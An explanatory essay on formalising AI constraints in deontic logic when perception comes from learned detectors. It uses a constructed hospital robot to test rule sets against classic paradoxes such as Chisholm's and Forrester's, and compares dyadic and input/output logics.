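# Specifying AI constraints in deontic logic when perception is learned

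## What a deontic constraint is and where learned perception enters

Deontic logic is the logic of obligation, permission and prohibition. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Deontic Logic* (2006), medieval philosophers, including Islamic ones as early as the tenth century, noticed that "must" and "may" behave much like "necessary" and "possible". The Finnish philosopher Georg Henrik von Wright launched the symbolic discipline with work he published in 1951. Computer scientists later adopted it to specify how their systems ought to behave, and AI researchers now use it to write down what a robot or software agent must, may and must not do.

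A rule of this kind has a normative part, the "must" or "may", and usually a factual part, such as "the light is red". Logicians have studied the normative part closely for seventy years but mostly take the factual part as settled. In a modern agent, a trained network supplies the factual part from camera images or other sensor data, and the network makes mistakes. So a rule with no logical flaws can still fail to keep a robot out of a room.

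### Obligation, permission and prohibition

A norm is a rule that makes something obligatory, permitted or forbidden. Write Op for "it is obligatory that p", Pp for "it is permitted that p" and Fp for "it is forbidden that p". Logicians usually take O as basic and define the other two from it, with ¬ for "not":

- Pp = ¬O¬p. Something is permitted when its opposite is not obligatory.
- Fp = O¬p. Something is forbidden when its opposite is obligatory.

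One could equally start from P and define Op as ¬P¬p. Either way, everything is exactly one of obligatory, forbidden or optional. Most practical norms also carry a condition. The conditional obligation O(a|b) means that a is obligatory in circumstances b. P(a|b) and F(a|b) likewise express conditional permission and prohibition.

A constructed example, a hospital delivery robot, shows the notation in use. The robot carries supplies between wards under three rules (∧ means "and"):

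- R1: it must not enter a room where a patient is being treated. F(enter | treatment).
- R2: if it has entered one, it must leave and alert a nurse. O(leave ∧ alert | entered ∧ treatment).
- R3: it may enter when carrying an emergency drug. P(enter | treatment ∧ drug).

R2 is a contrary-to-duty obligation, one that comes into force because somebody has violated another obligation. It applies only to wrongful entries, so it doesn't apply to a robot that entered with the drug under R3, which has violated nothing.

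The definition of P is too weak for R3, because it makes a permission just the absence of a prohibition, and R1 already imposes a prohibition. The hospital wants R3 to be an exception to R1, which Neufeld, Engesser and Tappler (2026), in *Scalable Learning of Challenging Normative Behaviours with Deep RL*, call a strong permission. They train agents to play Pac-Man under norms, and one of their rule sets forbids eating ghosts and then explicitly permits eating the blue one. These two norms contradict each other unless the second is read as an exception to the first.

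### Why a norm is neither a description nor a goal

In *On Norms In General*, the first chapter of his book *Norm and Action* (1963), von Wright separates norms from descriptions by looking at what people correct when words and world disagree. If nature departs from a supposed law of nature, scientists correct the law. If a citizen departs from the law of the state, the authorities in the first place correct the citizen. (Sometimes they change the law instead, he adds, perhaps to make it fit what people are capable of.)

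The example robot's report that nobody is treating a patient in room 12 is a description, and if it is false, whatever produced it needs repair. R1 is a norm, and if the robot enters during a treatment it has correctly recognised, the way it chooses its actions needs repair. Someone watching from the corridor would see the robot enter during a treatment in both cases and couldn't tell which repair it needed.

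Norms also differ from goals because a norm such as R1 still applies when the robot has nothing to gain by obeying. Von Wright uses the term "technical norms" for statements such as "if you want to make the hut habitable you ought to heat it", which depend on a goal. Someone who has no use for the hut has no reason to heat it. Makarova and Abbas (2025), in *Deontically Constrained Policy Improvement in Reinforcement Learning Agents*, separate goals from norms mathematically. Their example is a home-care robot whose mission is to quickly give a medication reminder, help with the shower and make a simple breakfast. The fastest order may clash with the expectation that breakfast follows the shower and medication follows breakfast. They encode the mission as a numerical reward and the expectations as a logical constraint, then look for the behaviour with the highest reward among those that satisfy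 the constraint.

A norm can be broken and still hold, and this matters in practice. *Introduction*, a survey of the field by McNamara and Prakken from the late 1990s, mentions a library database with the rule that borrowers ought to return books within three weeks. A database that treated the rule as a fact about its contents could never record a late book. The rule has to stay in force while the record shows the breach, because the fine depends on the breach. R2 depends on a breach of R1 in the same way.

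### Standard deontic logic

The basic modal logic of obligation, standard deontic logic, gives O a meaning by way of possible worlds, which are complete ways things might be. From the standpoint of any world w, some worlds count as ideal: those where everything goes as the norms of w require. Then

- Op is true at w when p holds in all the ideal worlds,
- Pp is true at w when p holds in at least one of them,
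- Fp is true at w when p holds in none.

The only condition is that every w has at least one ideal world. Two axioms carry most of the content (→ means "if … then"):

- K: O(p → q) → (Op → Oq)
- D: Op → ¬O¬p

Under K, if a conditional and its antecedent are both obligatory, so is its consequent. Suppose it ought to be that if the robot uses the lift, it signals first, and suppose it ought to use the lift. Then it ought to signal, because the conditional is true and the robot uses the lift in every ideal world, so it signals in every ideal world. Under D, nothing is obligatory together with its opposite. If both Op and O¬p were true at w, then p and ¬p would both hold in each ideal world, and there is at least one, so some world would contain a contradiction. The system also includes ordinary propositional logic and a rule that makes every theorem obligatory, which the Stanford Encyclopedia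 of Philosophy describes as mostly a convenience. Philosophers have disputed K, D and that rule.

The logic of necessity includes the principle that whatever is necessary is true. Standard deontic logic omits the corresponding principle, Op → p, which would mean that people always do what they ought to do. Op and ¬p can therefore be true together, because the actual world need not be among its own ideal worlds. By contrast, the Austrian philosopher Ernst Mally published a deontic system in 1926 in which one could prove that what ought to be the case and what is the case are equivalent, so the system could not distinguish obligation from fact.

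Paul McNamara warns in *Deontic Logic* (2006), an essay adapted from the encyclopedia's original entry, that "ideal" is a loaded word. The semantics divides worlds into acceptable and unacceptable but does not rank the unacceptable ones. This is a problem for R2 because the ideal worlds contain no wrongful entries, so they give no guidance on what to do after one. The best-known paradoxes of deontic logic arise from rules like R2.

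The semantics also takes for granted that each proposition is either true or false at each world, an assumption philosophers had little reason to worry about. The logician specifies these truth values as part of the model, using a function called the valuation, so nobody has to determine them by observation.

### The labelled Markov decision process

The usual mathematical model of an acting agent is the Markov decision process (MDP). It consists of a set S of states, a set A of actions, the probability Pr(s, a, s′) that action a taken in state s leads to state s′, and a reward R for each step. A policy assigns to each state either an action or a probability for each action. Reinforcement learning searches by trial and error for a policy that collects as much reward as possible over time.

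None of this contains words like "treatment". To connect an MDP with norms, researchers add a set AP of predicates, terms that are true or false of a situation, and a labelling function

L : S → 2^AP

which assigns to each state the set of predicates true in it. (2^AP is the set of all subsets of AP.) The result is a labelled MDP. Suppose the constructed robot waits outside a room where a nurse is changing a dressing, with no emergency drug on board. The label of that state is {treatment}. If the robot rolls in, the next label is {treatment, enter}. Whatever checks R1 reads only this sequence of labels, and on the second one it registers a violation.

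L holds the same information as the logician's valuation, but it lists the propositions true at each state rather than the worlds where each proposition is true. So engineers adopted, more or less without noticing, the logicians' assumption that somebody has already settled the facts.

### What stands in for the labelling function

Robots have no access to L, so they use a detector, a trained model that estimates from sensor data whether a predicate holds. *Neuro-Symbolic Predicate Learning for Semantic Safe Robot Control* (2026) describes one in which an object-recognition network picks out features of the objects in an image. A second network then uses those features to give each safety predicate a number between 0 and 1, rather than the true or false that L would give. For instance, it might give 0.9 for "the robot will collide with the obstacle".

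Parac, Nodari and colleagues (2026), in *Robust Reward Machine Learning and Execution in Noisy Environments*, put such a detector into the formal model. Their noisy labelled MDP replaces L with a function that returns a probability for each predicate. In the simplest version a yes-or-no sensor has two fixed properties. Sensitivity is the chance that it fires when the predicate holds, and specificity is the chance that it stays silent when the predicate does not. Together with the prior, the predicate's overall frequency, these yield the probability that the predicate holds given what the sensor did:

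P(holds | fires) = sensitivity × prior / [sensitivity × prior + (1 − specificity) × (1 − prior)]

In their worked case, an agent moves about a grid of 108 squares, two of which have a coffee machine. Its sensor has a sensitivity and specificity of 99%, but when it fires, the probability that the square has a coffee machine is only about 65%. Coffee machines are so rare that false alarms from the other 106 squares make up about a third of all alarms. A detector's accuracy alone is therefore a poor guide to how far to trust its labels.

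The hypothetical robot has a detector of this kind for "treatment". Treatment is under way in 20% of rooms (the prior). The detector misses 5% of treatments (95% sensitivity) and raises a false alarm in 10% of the other rooms (90% specificity). To keep the arithmetic simple, we assume the robot always knows where it is and what it is carrying.

Many agents have a second learned part, a world model, which is a trained network that represents the agent's situation and predicts the results of its actions. It replaces S and Pr in the MDP. The network represents a situation as a long list of numbers to which no person has assigned a meaning, rather than as a named state such as "outside room 12". An agent that plans with such a model needs labels for situations that have not happened yet. Before the robot moves, it has to determine whether treatment is under way in the room it predicts it will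 enter. The detector must determine this from the predicted numbers, because there is no camera image of that situation yet.

### What the formal work assumes

Most research on norm-following agents leaves all this outside the model. Makarova and Abbas include L in the definition of the MDP but don't explain where the labels come from. They carefully model uncertainty about what will happen. For example, one of their sample requirements is that the agent reach its goal and avoid a pit with probability at least 0.5. The agent can fall into a pit by bad luck, but not because it mistook the pit for floor. In *What if Pinocchio Were a Reinforcement Learning Agent*, a doctoral thesis on supervising learning agents with explicit norms, Alcaraz (2026) assumes that the states come already labelled and remarks that in practice one can compute the labels when the agent arrives in a state.

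Neufeld and colleagues say openly that a labelling function "would be a strong assumption in many real-world problems", and they suggest that another technique, such as object detection from images, could supply it. One of their Pac-Man agents does learn from raw screen images, but the component that tracks the norms still uses the true labels, and the network receives that component's output as an extra input alongside the image. The agent therefore has to recognise the ghosts in the image to play, but not to determine whether it has broken a rule.

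They give a good reason for this assumption, which is that it separates the problem of complying with norms from the problem of extracting labels from images. A researcher who tackled both at once would struggle to tell which had caused a failure. But a proof or an experiment that shows an agent obeying F(enter | treatment) then shows only that it obeys the label "treatment". Whether it also keeps out of rooms with patients under treatment depends on the detector. Parac and colleagues call the assumption of perfect labels a key limitation of most earlier work on their own problem, which is learning the structure of a task from labelled events.

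### Three tests of survival

A constraint "survives" here if it still does what it was written to do, which for R1 is keeping the robot out of rooms where staff are treating a patient. Remaining in force is not enough for someone who has to write or approve the rule, because R1 remains in force however often the robot breaks it. Three tests make this definition precise.

**The error test** is whether the constraint still works when the detector errs. Errors that look negligible one at a time can add up. *RM-VLM* (2026) reports an experiment on agents that track their progress through a task with labels from a network that reads images. When the agent treated every label as correct, randomly flipping 0.5%, 2% and 5% of the labels corrupted the tracked state in 15%, 46% and 75% of the episodes of one task. Any rule that depends on what the robot did earlier, as R2 does, is exposed to this problem.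 In the constructed robot, the same mistake can also defeat both R1 and R2. If the detector misses a treatment and keeps missing it once the robot is inside, R1 fails to stop the robot from entering and R2 fails to send it out again. The robot's log may show nothing wrong, because on Alcaraz's definition an agent violates a prohibition when its knowledge base implies that it has done the forbidden thing, and a treatment that the detector missed never gets into the knowledge base.

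The **shift test** is whether the constraint still works when conditions differ from those in training. The robot's 5% and 10% were measured in some set of rooms. On a ward with curtains round the beds, or at night, the detector may do much worse. The 20% can also change, for example during morning rounds, which makes the same alarm stronger or weaker evidence even though the detector is unchanged. Parac and colleagues measure their priors in the environment where the agent works and keep the sensor's properties fixed, which is reasonable in a grid world but doubtful in a hospital.

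The **retraining test** is whether the constraint still works after engineers retrain the model or replace it with one that represents the world differently. An update leaves the text of R1 unchanged but may change what the system counts as "treatment". A new network might group a nurse taking a pulse with a nurse chatting at the bedside, where the old one kept them apart. Or the detector might have learned to read the old world model's internal numbers, which mean something else in the new one. The boundary of the forbidden rooms could therefore move without anyone editing the rule, even if overall accuracy rises.

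## Testing a set of rules against the known paradoxes

The error, shift and retraining tests concern the learned parts of an agent, but a set of rules can fail even when every label is right. The rules may contradict each other, or they may imply something their author never meant. Deontic logicians have collected examples for decades and call them paradoxes. Most are short lists of sentences that sound sensible together in English but produce a contradiction or an absurd duty when written in standard deontic logic.

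Hatschka, Ciabattoni and Eiter (2023), in *Deontic Paradoxes in ASP with Weak Constraints*, describe and use the paradoxes as "sanity checks" for existing systems. They encoded several paradoxes without the unwanted results, then used the same encodings to build a filter that removes non-compliant moves for an agent playing Pac-Man. Anyone who writes rules for a machine can run the same checks before the machine acts on those rules.

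### Chisholm's paradox

The American philosopher Roderick Chisholm published the best-known paradox in 1963. With g for "Jones goes" and t for "Jones tells them he is coming", its most literal translation is:

1. It ought to be that Jones goes to the assistance of his neighbours: Og
2. It ought to be the case that, if he goes, he lets them know: O(g → t)
3. If he stays at home, he ought not to say that he is coming: ¬g → O¬t
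4. He does not go: ¬g

In English the four sentences seem consistent, and none of them seems to follow from the others. In standard deontic logic they lead to a contradiction in three steps:

5. Ot, from 1 and 2 by axiom K.
6. O¬t, from 3 and 4, because the condition in 3 is true.
7. ¬O¬t, from 5 by axiom D, which contradicts 6.

Line 5 uses deontic detachment, the principle that if p ought to be the case, and q ought to be the case if p is, then q ought to be the case. Line 6 uses factual detachment, the principle that if p is in fact the case, and q ought to be the case if p is, then q ought to be the case. Writing the conditionals with the two-place operator, as O(t|g) and O(¬t|¬g), doesn't remove the contradiction if both principles hold. Logics for that operator therefore differ in which principle they keep, as Loewer and Belzer observed in *Dyadic Deontic Detachment* (1983).

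Giving up either form of detachment causes a problem. Without factual detachment, Jones stays at home but still has a duty to phone his neighbours to say he is coming, and if he does, they will wait for help that never arrives. Without deontic detachment, he can't work out from sentences 1 and 2 that he ought to phone. That duty arises only once he has gone, although people usually need to phone before they set off.

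The literal translation puts O outside the conditional in sentence 2 and inside it in sentence 3, so an obvious repair is to write the two sentences alike. Benzmüller, Fuenmayor and Pasetto (2026), in *Mathematical Proof Assistants for Teaching Logic*, report what happens when the proof assistant Isabelle, a program that checks proofs and can search for counterexamples, examines all four combinations:

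| Sentence 2 | Sentence 3 | Result |
|---|---|---|
| O(g → t) | ¬g → O¬t | The four sentences are inconsistent |
| O(g → t) | O(¬g → ¬t) | Sentence 3 follows from sentence 1 |
| g → Ot | ¬g → O¬t | Sentence 2 follows from sentence 4 |
| g → Ot | O(¬g → ¬t) | Both of these redundancies occur |

The redundancies arise because classical logic counts "if p then q" as true whenever p is false. Jones goes in every ideal world, so "if he does not go, he does not tell them" is true in every ideal world, and O(¬g → ¬t) follows from Og. But O(¬g → t) follows for the same reason. So the formula does not specify what Jones should do if he stays at home, which was the purpose of sentence 3.

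### The same test on the hospital rules

The hypothetical hospital robot example has the same problem. Chisholm's set includes a rule for the case where the agent meets its first obligation, so we add a matching rule for the robot. If it stays out, it must not alert a nurse, because false alarms take nurses away from patients. We assume that a treatment is under way throughout and that the robot carries no emergency drug. We write e for "the robot enters" and a for "the robot alerts a nurse".

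1. O¬e (this is R1)
2. O(¬e → ¬a) (the false-alarm rule)
3. e → Oa (the alerting half of R2)
4. e (the robot has entered)
5. O¬a, from 1 and 2 by deontic detachment.
6. Oa, from 3 and 4 by factual detachment.
7. ¬O¬a, from 6 by D, which contradicts 5.

The robot's next action depends on its software. A filter that blocks every action contrary to some obligation would block both alerting the nurse and keeping quiet. A robot that uses only deontic detachment keeps quiet, while one that uses only factual detachment alerts the nurse, as the hospital wants.

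An engineer who sees the contradiction might move the O outside and write R2 as O(e → a). This removes the contradiction, but R2 now adds nothing to the robot's obligations, because R1 already implies O(e → a), just as it implies O(e → ¬a). A consistency check alone would pass this version, so the tester also has to check whether each rule follows from the others.

The remaining uniform version, ¬e → O¬a together with e → Oa, is also redundant, but this does little harm in a running robot. Many rule engines apply only rules whose conditions are true, so the other, trivially true rule has no effect. However, once the robot enters, R1 still gives O¬e and the second rule gives Oa. Together they give O(¬e ∧ a), a duty to stay out and raise the alarm. Logicians call this the pragmatic oddity. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Contrary-to-Duty Paradox* illustrates it with a duty to keep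 a promise and also apologise for not keeping it. A planner that tried to meet all the robot's obligations together would fail, because the robot has already entered.

R3, the exception for emergency drugs, needs one more test. Hatschka and colleagues discuss three rules for holiday cottages: there must be no fence; if there is a fence, it must be white; and a cottage by the sea may have a fence. These are a prohibition, a contrary-to-duty obligation and an exception, like R1, R2 and R3. In their encoding, the exception has to switch off both other rules, because a seaside fence breaks no rule and need not be white.

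R2 fails this test. Its condition, entered ∧ treatment, is also true of a robot that came in with the emergency drug, so the formula would require that robot to leave and alert a nurse. The condition should be entered ∧ treatment ∧ ¬drug. Rewriting R2 as an exception, such as "the robot may enter if it then leaves and alerts a nurse", would be a mistake, because the robot could then enter whenever it liked as long as it did both afterwards. Hatschka and colleagues warn against the same change with white fences because it weakens the original prohibition.

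### Forrester's gentle murder

James Forrester's paradox of 1984 needs only factual detachment, but it adds the inheritance rule: if q follows logically from p, then Oq follows from Op. The rule holds in standard deontic logic because, if p is true in every ideal world and can't be true without q, then q is true in every ideal world as well. With m for "Smith murders Jones" and g for "Smith murders Jones gently", the derivation runs:

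1. Smith ought not to murder Jones: O¬m
2. If Smith murders Jones, he ought to murder him gently: m → Og
3. Smith murders Jones: m
4. Og, from 2 and 3 by factual detachment.
5. g → m, because a gentle murder is a murder.
6. Om, from 4 and 5 by the inheritance rule.
7. ¬O¬m, from 6 by D, which contradicts 1.

An agent that acted on line 6 would commit the murder as a duty, on the grounds that it was going to commit it anyway.

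*Sequent calculi and interpolation for non-normal modal and deontic logics* (2019) applies a mechanical proof search to Forrester's argument and finds no derivation without line 5 as an extra premise. In a robot, such premises belong to the background definitions that link one predicate to another, so a tester who checked only the norms could miss the contradiction.

Suppose the hospital adds the rule "if the robot enters during a treatment, it must enter slowly". While the robot is still in the corridor, its world model predicts that it will enter. If the software treats that prediction as a fact, the robot acquires a duty to enter slowly. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *A Bit More on Chisholm's Paradox* raises this as a general objection to unrestricted factual detachment, because it implies that the mere fact that someone will do a horrible and avoidable thing makes a slightly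 less horrible thing obligatory. One response is to allow detachment only when the condition is settled, meaning that nobody can now prevent it. The robot in the corridor can still stay out, so it does not yet have a duty to enter slowly.

Other philosophers blame the wording of line 2. Walter Sinnott-Armstrong argued that the paradox rests on a confusion about scope, meaning which part of the sentence the "ought" governs. On this reading, the "ought" applies to the gentleness but not to the murder. Joaquin (2023), in *The Simplest Solution to the Deepest Paradox of Deontic Logic*, agrees with Forrester that the standard scope solution fails and offers a different one. He argues that "ought" is followed by an imperative such as "stop", rather than a description of somebody stopping. Line 5 is a plain fact, and no principle leads from a fact of that kind to a new duty, so line 6 does not follow.

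This may settle the matter for Smith, but it doesn't help the robot. A motion controller that receives the command "enter slowly" can't carry it out without entering, whether or not anyone has derived the command "enter", so the problem already arises at line 4. Writing the rule as a prohibition, "do not enter fast", is safer because the robot can comply by staying in the corridor. But a fast entry is an entry, so R1 already implies this prohibition, and the new rule is redundant in the same way as O(e → a). To prefer a slow wrongful entry to a fast one, the robot needs a ranking of the non-ideal worlds, which standard deontic logic lacks.

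R2 has Forrester's structure, because a robot can leave only a room it has entered, so "it ought to leave" implies "it ought to have entered". Attaching times to the obligations removes that problem, since the duty to stay out applies before the entry and the duty to leave applies afterwards. Times do not help with a duty to enter slowly, however, because the slow entry and the entry happen together, as do a gentle murder and the murder. McNamara and Prakken give this as the reason temporal solutions to Chisholm's paradox don't carry over to Forrester's.

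### Ross's paradox, free choice and the Good Samaritan

Inheritance also causes trouble when nobody has broken a rule. The Danish philosopher Alf Ross gave the standard example in 1941, with m for "the letter is posted" and b for "the letter is burned" (∨ means "or"):

1. Om
2. O(m ∨ b), from 1 by inheritance, because "posted" implies "posted or burned".

Line 2 sounds strange but is harmless by itself, because burning the letter would satisfy line 2 and still violate line 1. It becomes dangerous when combined with the principle that if you ought to do one thing or another and don't do the first, you ought to do the second. Persson, in *Alf Ross' paradox*, finds this principle among the premises of the philosopher Sven Danielsson. Together, line 2 and the principle imply that anyone who has failed to post the letter ought to burn it.

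Standard deontic logic doesn't contain this further principle, but software may well use something like it. Suppose the hospital tells its robot to deliver a parcel or return it to the stores. If the ward is closed, the robot should return the parcel. But if the hospital had only told the robot to deliver the parcel, and the robot's software derived "deliver it or drop it in the corridor", the robot would drop the parcel when it found the ward closed. A program can avoid this by treating an alternative as a fallback only if a person wrote it.

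Free choice permission concerns "may". A guest who hears "you may sleep on the sofa-bed or on the guest-room bed" concludes that either bed is fine. Standard deontic logic doesn't support this conclusion, because P(s ∨ g) is true even if only one of the beds is permitted. A robot with permission to wait in the corridor or the storeroom couldn't infer that it may wait in the corridor. It seems natural to add the missing principle, P(p ∨ q) → (Pp ∧ Pq), but the result is disastrous. Write c for "the robot waits in the corridor" and e again for "the robot enters":

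1. Pc
2. P(c ∨ e), from 1, because permission passes to logical consequences just as obligation does.
3. Pc ∧ Pe, from 2 by the new principle.

The robot has derived permission to enter the room from permission to wait in the corridor. The same derivation works with any other action in place of e, so a single permission permits everything. *Is Free Choice Permission Admissible in Classical Deontic Logic?* (2019) concludes that the principle must be restricted or abandoned. Its restricted version derives a separate permission only for an option that no obligation rules out, so R1 would block the last step. The simplest remedy is to write two permissions instead of one containing "or".

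Arthur Prior's Good Samaritan paradox (1958) begins with the sentence "Jones ought to help Smith, who has been robbed". With h for "Jones helps Smith" and r for "Smith has been robbed":

1. O(h ∧ r)
2. Or, from 1 by inheritance.

So Smith ought to have been robbed. In the hospital, an engineer might encode "the robot must report the spill it has found" as O(report ∧ spill), which implies O(spill). A robot that acted on O(spill) would knock over a bottle to have something to report. The engineer should write O(report | spill) instead, which keeps the spill out of the duty. Some philosophers, including Héctor-Neri Castañeda, have argued on similar grounds that the paradox is about conditional obligation and that inheritance is not at fault. Lennart Åqvist's variant, in which a guard ought to know that a bank is being robbed, is harder to rewrite because nobody can know of a robbery that isn't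 happening.

### Conflicts of duty

People sometimes promise one friend to attend a meeting and another to stay away, and so seem to have conflicting obligations. Axiom D rules this out, because under it Op and O¬p together produce a contradiction. In classical logic, anything follows from a contradiction.

Dropping D doesn't help. Suppose the hospital leaves out R3 and instead writes that the robot must take an emergency drug to the bedside at once. During a treatment, the robot then has a duty to enter and a duty to stay out. Let q be any statement, such as "the robot drives down the stairs".

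1. Oe (the emergency rule)
2. O¬e (R1)
3. O(e ∨ q), from 1 by inheritance.
4. O((e ∨ q) ∧ ¬e), from 2 and 3 by combining two obligations into one.
5. Oq, from 4 by inheritance, because "e or q" and "not e" together imply q.

The derivation doesn't use D. Van der Torre and Tan analyse the same pattern, weakening a duty and then combining it with another, under the name van Fraassen's paradox. Logicians call the result deontic explosion, because one conflict makes everything obligatory. Everything also becomes forbidden, since the derivation works equally for ¬q. A robot that treats obligations as goals could then do anything, and a filter that blocks forbidden actions would block every action.

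In the possible-worlds picture, this happens because no world contains both an entry and no entry. The set of ideal worlds is therefore empty, and any statement is true of every member of an empty set. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy adds that the logic treats having two conflicting duties as equivalent to having a duty to bring about a contradiction. Conflicting duties are common, while a duty to bring about a contradiction hardly makes sense.

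Explosion also makes dropping D a poor answer to Chisholm's paradox. Without D, Jones's duties to tell and not to tell can both hold consistently, but together they make everything else obligatory. In practice, most conflicts need priorities. Hatschka and colleagues consider someone who has promised to meet a friend for dinner and whose child then needs to go to hospital. They give the duty to the child a higher priority, and their program returns only that duty.

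### Which paradoxes an engineer can ignore

Philosophers have often dismissed some of these paradoxes as puzzles about English. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Dagfinn Føllesdal and Risto Hilpinen attributed Ross's paradox to elementary confusion, and Castañeda thought the inference valid but odd to say. An engineer can reply more simply that the robot's software never performs the faulty inference. A program that checks R1 by comparing the labels "enter" and "treatment" does not need to derive a duty to post a letter or burn it.

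This reply is mostly right about Ross's paradox, free choice and the Good Samaritan. All three arise when someone derives new duties or permissions from old ones, and careful wording avoids them. The reply is weaker when the rules are given to a general theorem prover, which may use any inference its logic allows. Removing inheritance from the logic would also be drastic. Danielsson (2008) remarks in *Alf Ross igen* that not much of von Wright's 1951 logic would be left without it.

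The reply doesn't work for Chisholm's paradox, Forrester's paradox or conflicts of duty. These arise from what the rules require after the robot has violated one, or when it can't obey them all, and it still has to act in those situations. *Modeling Deontic Modal Logic in ASP* (2025) avoids Chisholm's contradiction by writing norms as constraints that other considerations may preempt. This design is reasonable, but someone still has to decide which constraint to preempt once the robot is in the room. Chisholm's paradox is the problem of making that decision without cancelling R1 or making R2 empty.

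An engineer cannot always avoid Chisholm's paradox by attaching times or actions to the rules. Henry Prakken and Marek Sergot devised an example, retold in slightly altered form by the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, that consists of four sentences: there ought to be no dogs; if there are no dogs, there ought to be no warning signs; if there are dogs, there ought to be warning signs; and there are dogs. These sentences have the same structure as Chisholm's, but they describe no action or sequence of events.

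Contrary-to-duty rules are also common outside philosophy. *Logical Modalities within the European AI Act* (2025) identifies one in Article 20 of the Act and another in which a violation by a notified body creates an obligation for the authority that oversees it. McNamara and Prakken describe earlier work by computer scientists who used deontic logic to specify what a fault-tolerant system must do after a failure.

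Learned perception makes such rules more important, because an agent with an imperfect detector will break its rules even if it always acts on the detector's labels. In the constructed hospital, a robot that enters whenever the detector doesn't report a treatment will wrongly enter about 1% of the rooms it tries (5% of 20%). R2 has to handle each of these entries, provided the detector picks up the treatment once the robot is inside.

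Logicians have designed many systems to pass these tests, but a system that handles the familiar examples can still fail on a new one. José Carmo and Andrew Jones have revised their logic of contrary-to-duty obligations several times since 1997. Kjos-Hanssen (2026) found a limited form of explosion in the 2022 version in *Classification and deontic explosion for contrary-to-duty obligations*. He assumes that a student who gets an A or a B ought to get the A, and that one who gets a C or a D ought to get the C. The logic then implies that a student who can no longer get an A ought to get a C, even though a B is still possible.

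## Choosing a logic for the rules

Standard deontic logic only divides worlds into ideal and non-ideal ones, so it gives a robot no guidance once it has broken a rule. Logicians have built many replacements. Parent (2026), in *Defeasible Conditional Obligation in a Two-tiered Preference-based Semantics (Extended Version)*, sorts the logics of conditional obligation into two groups. Preference-based logics rank possible worlds and handle contrary-to-duty obligations well, while norm-based logics calculate duties from an explicit list of norms and handle exceptions well. A logic for the constructed hospital must handle both, because R2 is a contrary-to-duty obligation and R3 is an exception.

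### Ranking the worlds

Dyadic deontic logic is named for the two places in its obligation operator, O(a|b). In 1969 the philosopher Bengt Hansson interpreted this operator by ranking worlds from better to worse. O(a|b) holds when a is true in all the best worlds where b is true. According to *Dyadic obligations* (2024), Hansson, Bas van Fraassen and David Lewis all held that contrary-to-duty obligations call for such a ranking.

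Take the hospital rules that produced a contradiction in standard deontic logic: stay out; if you stay out, do not alert a nurse; if you enter, alert one. A treatment is under way and the robot has no emergency drug. This ranking satisfies all three rules:

- Best: the robot stays out and does not alert a nurse.
- Middle: it enters and alerts a nurse.
- Worst: it enters and alerts nobody, or it stays out and raises a false alarm.

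A robot that has entered ought to do whatever it does in the best worlds where it enters. It alerts a nurse in those worlds, so O(alert|enter) holds alongside O(¬enter) without contradiction. Forrester's paradox disappears in the same way if gentle murders rank below no murder and above brutal ones.

Using dyadic obligation means giving up factual detachment, the inference from O(alert|enter) and enter to O(alert). The best world contains no alert, so O(¬alert) stays true even after the robot has entered. To learn what to do now, the robot must put its circumstances after the bar and evaluate O(alert|enter). A planner also has to ignore some true formulas. For example, O(enter|enter) always holds, because the best worlds with an entry all contain an entry. This formula is harmless unless the planner treats it as an order to enter. *Normative Conditional Reasoning as a Fragment of HOL* (2023)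 includes this identity principle among the axioms for dyadic obligation.

General rules should also cover special cases. A robot that must stay out during a treatment should conclude that it must stay out during a treatment on a Tuesday. A ranking of worlds alone doesn't support adding a condition in this way, because the best worlds with a Tuesday treatment need not be among the best worlds with a treatment. Parent remarks that without this step, obligations would fail as cues for action. But allowing it freely brings back Forrester's paradox. As van der Torre and Tan show, "Smith should not kill Jones" then implies "given that Smith kills Jones, he should not kill him", which clashes with his duty to kill gently if he kills. Allowing only conditions that are compatible with the duty doesn't prevent the clash. The duty not to kill implies a weaker duty not to kill gently, and because that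 duty is compatible with killing, we can still add the condition that Smith kills Jones. Van der Torre and Tan block this by letting a derivation add conditions first and weaken conclusions afterwards, but not the reverse.

Exceptions cause more trouble. Together, R1 and R3 imply that the robot ought not to carry emergency drugs during a treatment:

1. In every best treatment world, the robot stays out (R1).
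2. Suppose that in one of these worlds it has the drug on board.
3. Then the best worlds with both a treatment and the drug are all among the best treatment worlds, so the robot stays out in all of them.
4. But it enters in at least one of them (R3).
5. So the supposition is false, and in every best treatment world the robot has no drug.

When a logic ranks worlds from best to worst, it can end up prohibiting the circumstances in which an exception to a rule applies. Parent calls this the fallacy of the prohibited exception and takes his example from the philosopher John Horty. Suppose you ought not to eat with your fingers, but ought to do so when served asparagus. If the ranking covers every pair of worlds, it implies that you ought not to be served asparagus. An earlier repair by James Delgrande removes this conclusion but also loses the general rule about fingers, so a compliance checker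 has no general rule to apply. Parent instead adds a second ranking, of how normal the worlds are. He evaluates the general rule only in the most normal worlds, where nobody serves asparagus, and he does not count eating asparagus with one's fingers as a violation.

His definitions also give a test for telling an exception from a contrary-to-duty obligation, which is whether the special rule's condition can hold while everyone obeys the general rule. R3 can be an exception to R1 because a robot can carry the drug and stay out, but R2 can't be, because it applies only after a robot has entered and so broken R1.

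### Treating norms as pairs

David Makinson and Leendert van der Torre introduced input/output logic in 2000. Part of their motivation, as *Reasoning in Non-Probabilistic Uncertainty* (2017) explains, was that norms are neither true nor false, although most deontic logics treat them as if they were. They write a norm as a pair (a, x), meaning that in situation a, x is obligatory. A separate operation then turns facts (the input) into duties (the output). The simplest one has three steps:

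1. Take the facts and everything that follows from them logically.
2. Collect x from every pair whose a is among these.
3. Add everything that follows logically from what was collected.

The hospital's pairs are (treatment, ¬enter), (¬enter, ¬alert) and (enter, alert). Given the input that a treatment is under way and the robot has entered, the simplest operation returns ¬enter and alert. The second pair does not apply because ¬enter is a duty here rather than a fact.

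A stronger operation, reusable output, feeds duties back in as facts, which amounts to deontic detachment. ¬enter then triggers ¬alert, and the output contradicts itself. *A Reduction of Input/Output Logics to SAT* (2025) reports the same result for Chisholm's own sentences. There are eight operations in all, so whoever writes the rules must explicitly choose a form of detachment rather than inherit one from the logic.

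In 2001 Makinson and van der Torre added constraints to input/output logic. The program discards just enough norms to keep the output consistent with a given set of formulas. If the constraint is that the robot has entered, the program discards the pair (treatment, ¬enter), which contradicts it, and keeps the other two pairs. The output is "alert". This is the right action, but the calculation no longer contains the rule that the robot broke. *A geometrical view of I/O logic* (2019) describes discarding the primary obligation as the standard approach in input/output logic. An engineer who wants a record of violations could run the calculation twice, once without constraints for the log and once with them for the next action.

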